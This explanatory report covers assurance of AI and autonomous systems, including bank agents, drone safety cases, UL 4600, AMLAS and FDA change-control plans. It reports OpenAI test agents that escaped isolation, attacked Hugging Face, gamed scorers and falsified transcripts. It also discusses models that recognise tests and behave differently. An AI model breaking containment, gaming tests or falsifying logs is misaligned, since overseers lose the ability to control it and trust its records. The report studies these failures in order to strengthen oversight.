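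US banks would find such a document useful partly because their regulators have not supplied one. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), issued jointly with two other agencies in April 2026, excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It therefore covers a statistical model that scores a loan applicant, but not an agent that reads the score and drafts the decision.

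The gap is narrower than it sounds because, under the same footnote, a bank's own risk management should determine suitable controls for anything the guidance leaves out, and the guidance is not enforceable even for the models it covers. Under the guidance, a bank that extends a model beyond its original use should consider further analysis and review its controls, a principle that would suit agents well. According to KPMG (2026), the agencies plan to ask the public for information about AI models, including generative and agentic ones.

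### Agents that change after the test

The profile assumes that a bank will know when its agent has changed. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, question that assumption. They reviewed 240 documented testing practices, identified eight assumptions that testers usually make, and concluded that all eight are less reliable for agents. These include the assumptions that testers can specify the system's inputs, that repeated runs produce similar behaviour, and that evidence stays current.

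An agent with a memory can move outside the conditions it was tested in even when its model, code and permissions stay the same. Suppose testers start each run with an empty memory, and after a month in service the agent has stored 1,000 notes about earlier cases. A mistaken note from the second day may have influenced every decision since, but nothing on a list of changes to the system would invalidate the tests. The agent can also choose its own sources and tools, so it may be using a combination that nobody tested.

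Testing agents separately can miss problems that arise when they interact. Hsu and colleagues describe one agent that retrieves data, a second that prepares a transaction and a third that submits it. Together they can make a payment, which none of them could do alone. A bank that uses these agents has to list that combined action in the operating envelope for the whole group.

Richard and colleagues found no support in the documented record for broad claims about how a whole military system will behave. They think testers could still support narrower claims about a bounded mission, a limit that software enforces while the agent runs, or the measured spread of results across repeated runs. Even these depend on methods that are not yet mature. Some of the evidence can only be gathered once the system is in use, so the decision to use it must stay under review, with an expiry date for old evidence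 and a named person responsible for the remaining uncertainty.

This conclusion seems right for banks as well. It is uncomfortable for a commander, who may have to withdraw an agent during an operation because the evidence supporting its use no longer applies.

### Agents that crossed their limits

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills and had meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of the agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 had joined the attack.

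Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because the test contained mistakes its designers had not noticed. These agents looked for ways to cheat, and the attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked. Agents joined in even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

Two declared limits failed here. The isolation failed because the agents shared a service that nobody had designed to keep them apart. The limit on their tasks was an instruction, which they disregarded. Testing agents one at a time could not have revealed the large joint projects that followed.

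The incident also casts doubt on records of what agents did. Agents had successfully falsified entries, all on a small scale, in about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated. A bank that relies on logs to show that its agent stayed within its permissions therefore needs logs that the agent cannot edit. *AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026) similarly advises organisations to distinguish an agent's own account of an action from the authoritative record of it.

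The incident is a poor guide to how often a bank's agent would do something similar, because a hacking test rewards breaking in and some of these agents ran on an unusually persistent internal model. It does show that writing down an agent's limits is not evidence that the agent is contained.

### Tests that the model recognises

Stress tests and failure counts both rely on a system behaving the same way in tests as in use. Unlike a camera, a language model may detect that it is being tested, from an artificial name, an unlikely coincidence or a tool that returns nothing, and behave differently.

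Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 1% of ordinary runs, but recognises 90% of tests as tests and never breaks the rule in those. The measured failure rate will be 0.1%, a tenth of the true rate. In 3,000 tests the bank would see about 3 failures instead of 30. Running more tests of the same kind would make the bank more confident in the wrong figure without correcting it.

Language models sometimes show signs of recognising that they are being evaluated. Good test results therefore need support from other evidence, although recognising a test does not prove that a model would behave worse outside it.

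An agent can also behave worse when it detects that it is being tested. The agents that attacked Hugging Face detected that they would be scored, and much of what they did was aimed at fooling the scorer. A bank's agent that isn't being scored might cheat less, so a failure rate measured in tests could be too high or too low.

Running the agent in shadow mode on real cases should help, because real cases contain fewer clues that it is being tested. But the bank cannot control when real criminals will attempt the rare and dangerous cases it most wants to see. Hsu and colleagues say it is still an open question how to keep benchmarks trustworthy when agents recognise them.

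### Limits that rest on what a model cannot do

A developer can also argue that a model is safe because it isn't capable enough to cause a particular harm. In 2025 Anthropic argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low risk of sabotage. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company extended this conclusion to future models within a stated scope. Newer models have since needed their own reports, and METR (2026) reviewed one on Claude Opus 4.6 in March.

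A developer who extends a conclusion in this way needs to take particular care when the conclusion depends on what the earlier models could not do, because a new model may have an ability they lacked. Unless the stated scope rules out that possibility, the developer has to test again.

The same problem can arise for a customer. Suppose a bank's agent can reach a badly protected server, and the bank tolerates this because the agent has never managed to break in. If the supplier then replaces the model with a better one, the agent may succeed, even though its permissions, its instructions and the server haven't changed. An argument from inability therefore applies to only one version of the model, and the bank would have to repeat the test before each replacement.

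Such tests also need more attempts than one might expect. If an agent fails in all of 20 attempts to break in, its true success rate could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence. At that rate, if 30 copies of the agent each made one independent attempt, at least one would almost certainly succeed. The testers may also have given the agent too little time or poor tools, or it may have recognised the test and held back.

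### Enforcing permissions outside the model

The best way to address these doubts is to depend less on the model's behaviour. If the banking agent's login cannot move money, the payments system will refuse the transfer even if the agent is confused, has been deceived or keeps trying. Engineers can check a rule like this with ordinary methods, much as they can check the simple controller that takes over from a complex one in an aircraft. Cuneo and colleagues recommend that, where feasible, organisations enforce their most important prohibitions independently of how the agent interprets them.

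Some checks have to happen at different times. Bensalem and colleagues give the example of a care robot that has to visit three rooms. Before the robot sets off, one check compares its plan with its instructions and the home's policies. A second uses the robot's sensors to detect that staff have closed one of the rooms for a medical procedure, and a third controls the robot's movements while it drives. The first check cannot detect the closure, however well engineers design it.

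The middle check can also shrink what Bensalem and colleagues call the autonomy envelope, which consists of the robot's level of autonomy, its permitted tools and actions, and how long it may continue before a checkpoint. If each of the three checks fails in 1% of runs, then at most 3% of runs have any failed check, even if the failures are linked.

Outside enforcement works best for actions that a bank can name and block. It is weaker where the control has a flaw. In OpenAI's test, the agents found a way around isolation that was meant to be outside their control. If a barrier holds only because today's model cannot find its flaw, the case for its safety is another argument from inability.

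Enforcement can also concentrate risk. Hsu and colleagues report that 20,000 employees at BNY, a US bank, are building agents on one shared platform. If every agent gets its limits from the same software, a single flaw in that software invalidates all their profiles. Some banks also have so many old systems that they may struggle to list every tool an agent could use, which would leave them unable to block the ones they missed.

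Finally, an agent can do harm with the permissions it needs for its job. Suppose 30 of the 3,000 alerts in a month involve real laundering. The agent recommends dismissing six of those 30, and the analysts catch four of the six mistakes. The other two launderers keep their accounts, even though the agent only read, analysed, drafted and recommended, as its profile allows.

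## Combining the evidence in a safety case

The delivery drone's manufacturer now has a list of declared limits, a fault tree, test results, monitors and flight records, but it still has to show that together they justify lowering parcels near people. A safety case does this by linking each piece of evidence to a claim about safety. The UN's new rules for driverless vehicles require one, and older industries adopted the method after disasters such as the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform.

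### Claims, arguments and evidence

*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) works through the example of an insulin pump. The top claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use. The makers first define the terms of this claim. A design document specifies the pump, the user's guide specifies routine use, and "adequately safe" means that they have reduced every risk as far as is reasonably practicable. They then argue that the pump is safe because they have dealt with every hazard on a list: low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. They make a separate claim for each hazard and keep dividing the claims until they can support each one directly with evidence, such as a test result. Engineers often draw the whole argument as a tree.

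The argument also depends on the list being complete. In Hawkins's example, the makers learn that some patients have had allergic reactions to the materials in such pumps. The pump could hurt someone even if all three original claims were true, so the makers add a fourth claim.

The top claim for the drone might be that it lowers a parcel onto somebody at most once in a million deliveries made within its declared limits. Five claims could support it.

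| Claim | Main evidence | Doubt that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The declared limits describe the conditions well enough | A structured list of conditions, checked against recorded flights | The list leaves out something important, such as snow |
| Inside the limits, the detector misses at most one person in 1,000 | About 3,000 test flights over people without a miss | The testers all stood up, and some customers sunbathe |
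| The drone notices when it leaves its limits | Flights that break each limit on purpose | A wet lens blurs the picture on a dry day, and no monitor reacts |
| The fallback works: the drone keeps its parcel and climbs | Fault analysis, checked by causing faults on purpose | One fault disables both the detector and the fallback |
| The manufacturer keeps the limits up to date | Records of near misses in service | Operators don't report near misses |

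Writing out the argument shows that a miss rate of one in 1,000 is low enough only if somebody is at the drop point in no more than one delivery in 100 and the operator catches nine misses in ten. The table includes neither condition, so the manufacturer has to add both as claims and find evidence for them.

A defeater is a doubt that would undermine part of a safety case. Some defeaters contradict a claim directly, as a video of a parcel landing on a sunbather would. Others show that the evidence doesn't support the claim. In the drone's fault tree, for example, glare affects both the detector and the operator, so the manufacturer can't multiply their miss rates, even if the detector still meets its target.

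### What UL 4600 and AMLAS ask for

UL 4600 is a US standard for judging the safety cases of driverless vehicles and other products that work without human supervision. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) describes the third edition, which added driverless lorries. The standard sets goals and lets each company decide how to meet them. To avoid hitting pedestrians, for instance, a vehicle might steer around those it detects, or stop if it can't.

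The standard also lists topics that a safety case should address. UL calls these lists non-exhaustive and expects design teams to add whatever else matters in their own operational design domain (ODD). A company running taxis in Phoenix, for example, would have to consider dust storms even if no list mentioned them. UL calls the requirements "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable case. Outsiders may find it hard to judge whether a company added enough, because the company does not have to publish its case, according to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*. An assessor's report states how far the company met the standard, but not what the case contains.

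AMLAS, a method from the University of York, covers only the learned component. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages: setting the scope, writing safety requirements, managing data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. At the end of each stage, the developer fills in a standard argument with its own evidence.

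AMLAS requires a written description of the operating environment, which the developer uses to set requirements for the data. The data must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. For the drone, relevant pictures are taken from the right height with the camera pointing down, and a complete set covers every declared lighting condition. As a warning about unbalanced data, Hawkins and colleagues cite a DeepMind model for predicting acute kidney failure, because 93.6% of its training data came from male patients.

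The method has produced full safety cases. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents one for the learned part of a car's emergency brake for pedestrians, and notes that the process results in 34 pieces of evidence. But AMLAS assumes that somebody has already set the right requirement for the component. One of its sample requirements is to identify people with an accuracy of at least 0.93. Excellent evidence could show that a detector meets this requirement, and the detector could still be far too unreliable for the drone. The University of York's companion guidance, SACE, covers the whole system and starts by defining and validating a model of the operating domain.

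### How the kinds of evidence interact

A proof can replace many tests within the conditions it covers. Suppose the manufacturer proves that the flight controller never lets the drone sink below 20 metres at descent speeds of up to 4 metres per second and in gusts of up to 10 metres per second. Without the proof, the manufacturer would need about 30,000 test descents to support a failure rate as low as 1 in 10,000. The proof assumes that the altimeter is accurate to within a metre, so the manufacturer can use its test flights to check the altimeter instead.

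The same happens when engineers try to make a whole safety case logically watertight. Graydon explains in *Formal Assurance Arguments* that most safety cases rest on the premises that engineers looked for hazards adequately and dealt with all those they found. Changing the first premise to "we found every hazard" makes the conclusion certain if the premises are true, but it only moves the uncertainty into that premise.

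Evidence from service can contradict a simulation, and combining the two can hide the conflict. Suppose the detector misses 100 people in a million simulated encounters, or 1 in 10,000. In its first million real deliveries, the drone encounters 10,000 people, and video shows that the detector missed five, which suggests a rate of about 1 in 2,000. If the simulated rate were correct, the manufacturer would expect one miss, and the chance of five or more would be only about 0.4%. Adding the two sets of data gives 105 misses in 1,010,000 encounters, or about 1 in 9,600, which makes the simulation look accurate. The manufacturer should stop relying on the simulated figure until it can explain the difference.

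Several weak pieces of evidence can support a claim strongly if they have different weaknesses. Suppose the test results, the coverage check and the monitor's thresholds each have a 10% chance of being misleading. If these chances are independent, the chance that all three are misleading is 1 in 1,000. But if the 10% is the chance that the team labelling the pictures skipped people lying down, and this would make all three misleading, the chance is still 10%. Paying a second team to relabel a few hundred pictures might reduce it, but running more tests with the same labels would not.

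### How engineers judge confidence

Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, interviewed 19 people who had worked on real safety cases or similar documents. The interviewees most often relied on review by colleagues, searches for defeaters, and checklists. They preferred these to numerical methods, which they were wary of.

Many numerical methods assign a probability to each piece of evidence and combine these up the tree. If each of the drone's five claims has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is 23% if they are independent, and at most 25% however they depend on each other. The calculation is simple, but the 5% is usually someone's opinion. Diemert and colleagues report that when Graydon and Holloway tried to reproduce the worked examples behind several such methods, they mostly failed or got implausible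 results.

Another method counts defeaters, so a score of nine out of ten means engineers have resolved nine of the ten doubts they listed. This gives a spelling mistake in the manual the same weight as a detector that fails in low sun. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes a stricter rule, under which an unresolved doubt leaves the claim it affects, and every claim above that one, unsupported. This seems right for the drone's low-sun problem. But both rules create bad incentives. Counting encourages a company to list trivial doubts that it can easily resolve, and the strict rule discourages it from looking for serious ones.

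### Whether reviewers find the flaws

Safety cases are slow to review. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) notes that large ones run to hundreds of pages, and that their authors may assume reviewers know the system as well as its developers do.

In an early study, *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues had two members of their team separately look for faulty reasoning in three real safety cases. One case supported a plan to let aircraft over Europe fly with less vertical distance between them. In its nine pages of diagrams, one reviewer found 15 flaws and the other 18, but only four were on both lists. The lists differed partly because one reviewer stopped marking a mistake that kept recurring. In a case about managing European airspace as a whole, they found 10 and 8 flaws, again with four in common. In a case about storing radioactive waste, one reviewer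 reported three flaws and the other none, and they later agreed that two of the three were real.

The overlap gives a rough idea of how many flaws both reviewers missed. In the airspace case, the second reviewer found four of the first reviewer's ten flaws, or 40%. If the second reviewer also found 40% of all the flaws, that reviewer's eight findings imply a total of 20. Together the reviewers found 14, so about six would remain. The true number could be higher, because reviewers tend to find the same easy flaws and miss the same hard ones.

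Both reviewers noticed that the airspace case's argument from the safety of each region to the safety of the whole omitted aircraft crossing between regions. A manufacturer that tests micro-ODDs separately can make the same mistake.

Recent safety cases for AI models have similar problems. Google DeepMind wrote one arguing that a model was unable to scheme, meaning to pursue its own goals deceptively. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), outside reviewers found an incomplete top claim, poorly defined terms, missing reasons for some steps and unresolved defeaters. Two reviewers checked the logic by each taking a different branch of the argument and then criticising each other's work. Because Greenwell and colleagues' reviewers agreed so little, it may be worth having two people each review the whole argument separately.

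These studies show that reviewers can find bad reasoning, but that a single reviewer misses a lot of it. They did not measure whether fixing the reasoning made any system safer.

### Confirmation bias and the Nimrod

Nancy Leveson, who developed the STPA method of hazard analysis, argues that safety cases can make flaws harder to find. As Hawkins summarises the criticism, developers start from the conclusion that the system is safe and look for evidence to support it. They often write the case after finishing the design, when changes are expensive, and some treat it as paperwork.

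On 2 September 2006, fuel leaked onto a hot pipe in an RAF Nimrod patrol aircraft over Afghanistan, and the fire killed all 14 people on board. Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry and describes its findings about the aircraft's safety case in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017). The Ministry of Defence had outsourced the safety case to the original manufacturers. The crews and engineers who worked with the aircraft had no part in it, and few knew that it existed. When officials signed it off, 40% of the risks were still open or poorly controlled, including the one that caused the fire.

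The Nimrod safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to passages from the inquiry's report in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The inquiry blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record is evidence, but the aircraft had aged, its crews were using it more heavily, and it had leaked fuel since the 1970s.

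Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who defend safety cases, reject the premise that developers write them only at the end of a project, but consider the risk of confirmation bias credible. In a 2014 mailing-list discussion of *The Next Accident Awaits*, Peter Ladkin questioned whether this bias is peculiar to safety cases, asking why the engineers who approve civil aircraft equipment would not suffer from it just as badly. They may well, but a document that has to end with "the system is safe" seems especially likely to encourage it. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) searched two decades of research and frequently found papers that contained parts of a safety case but never mentioned a defeater.

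Haddon-Cave still calls safety cases invaluable, but recommends renaming them "Risk Cases", keeping them short, writing them in-house and giving front-line crews a major role. For the drone, the last of these would mean asking operators which deliveries worry them.

Hawkins wants developers to challenge their own argument every time they add a level to it, before independent reviewers see it. They can then refute a challenge, change the design, add evidence, restrict how people use the system, or monitor for the problem. Developers should also record each challenge and response so that reviewers can see what they considered.

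*Assurance 2.0* (2020) goes further and proposes writing a countercase, a full argument that the system is not safe. It notes that outside reviewers usually see a case only occasionally and late. The drone's manufacturer could give two engineers a month to argue that the drone will hit somebody, and they would probably start with low sun. This seems the most promising remedy, because those engineers succeed by finding a fatal flaw. It depends on the company choosing good engineers and not punishing them if they find one.

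AI can also suggest doubts about a safety case, known as defeaters. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) uses 171 AI-generated defeaters for two industrial safety cases. One is a doubt about relying entirely on a single system to detect beam loss in CERN's particle collider. People still have to decide which doubts matter. In the original study, reviewers scored each one by hand for whether it was specific and reasonable.

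### Keeping the case valid after a change

A safety case can stop being valid when the model, the equipment or the surroundings change. Hawkins advises developers to work out which claims a change affects and, if necessary, to restrict the system's use until they have updated the case. For example, if five misses in service cast doubt on the drone's simulated results, the manufacturer might ban flights in low sun while it investigates.

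Seeking new approval for every update would be slow. In the United States, makers of medical devices generally have to apply again before making a significant change. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of AI devices avoid some of these applications by submitting a predetermined change control plan with their application to sell the device. According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, the plan describes the intended changes, how the company will develop, test and introduce them, and what effects they may have. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. The FDA finalised its guidance in December 2024 and issued the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025.

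Suppose a company sells software that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs from two models of camera. Its plan might allow it to retrain the software for a third camera and release the new version, provided that version detects at least 95% of severe cases in photographs from each camera. The company would need a new application to make the software detect glaucoma as well, because that would change what the device is for. It would generally also need one to change the plan itself, for example by lowering the pass mark to 93%.

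If the plan required only that each version be no more than one percentage point worse than the last, ten updates could lower detection from 97% to 87% without breaking the rule. A fixed pass mark prevents this. The company could also keep retraining until a version passed by luck. If each inadequate version has a 5% chance of passing, and the company tries ten, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes. The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts or make the test stricter after each failure.

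The FDA does not regulate drones, but the delivery drone's manufacturer could agree a similar plan with its own regulator.

| Change | What the manufacturer has to check again | Approval under such a plan |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained detector, same limits | Miss rate and the monitor's thresholds | In advance, if the new version passes the agreed tests |
| New camera | Declared limits, miss rate, monitor and fallback | In advance, but only if the plan covers that camera |
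| Deliveries after sunset | All five claims, and how well the operator can see | New approval |

Agreeing on the tests in advance saves time on approval, but the manufacturer still has to repeat the test flights for each retrained detector.

Such a plan covers only changes the manufacturer makes. If hammocks became popular, the detector might start missing people lying under trees, even though nobody had changed the drone. The manufacturer would learn of this from near misses, if operators reported them. An expiry date on the safety case, like the one-month limit proposed for a bank's agent, would make the manufacturer look for such changes even when nobody had reported any.
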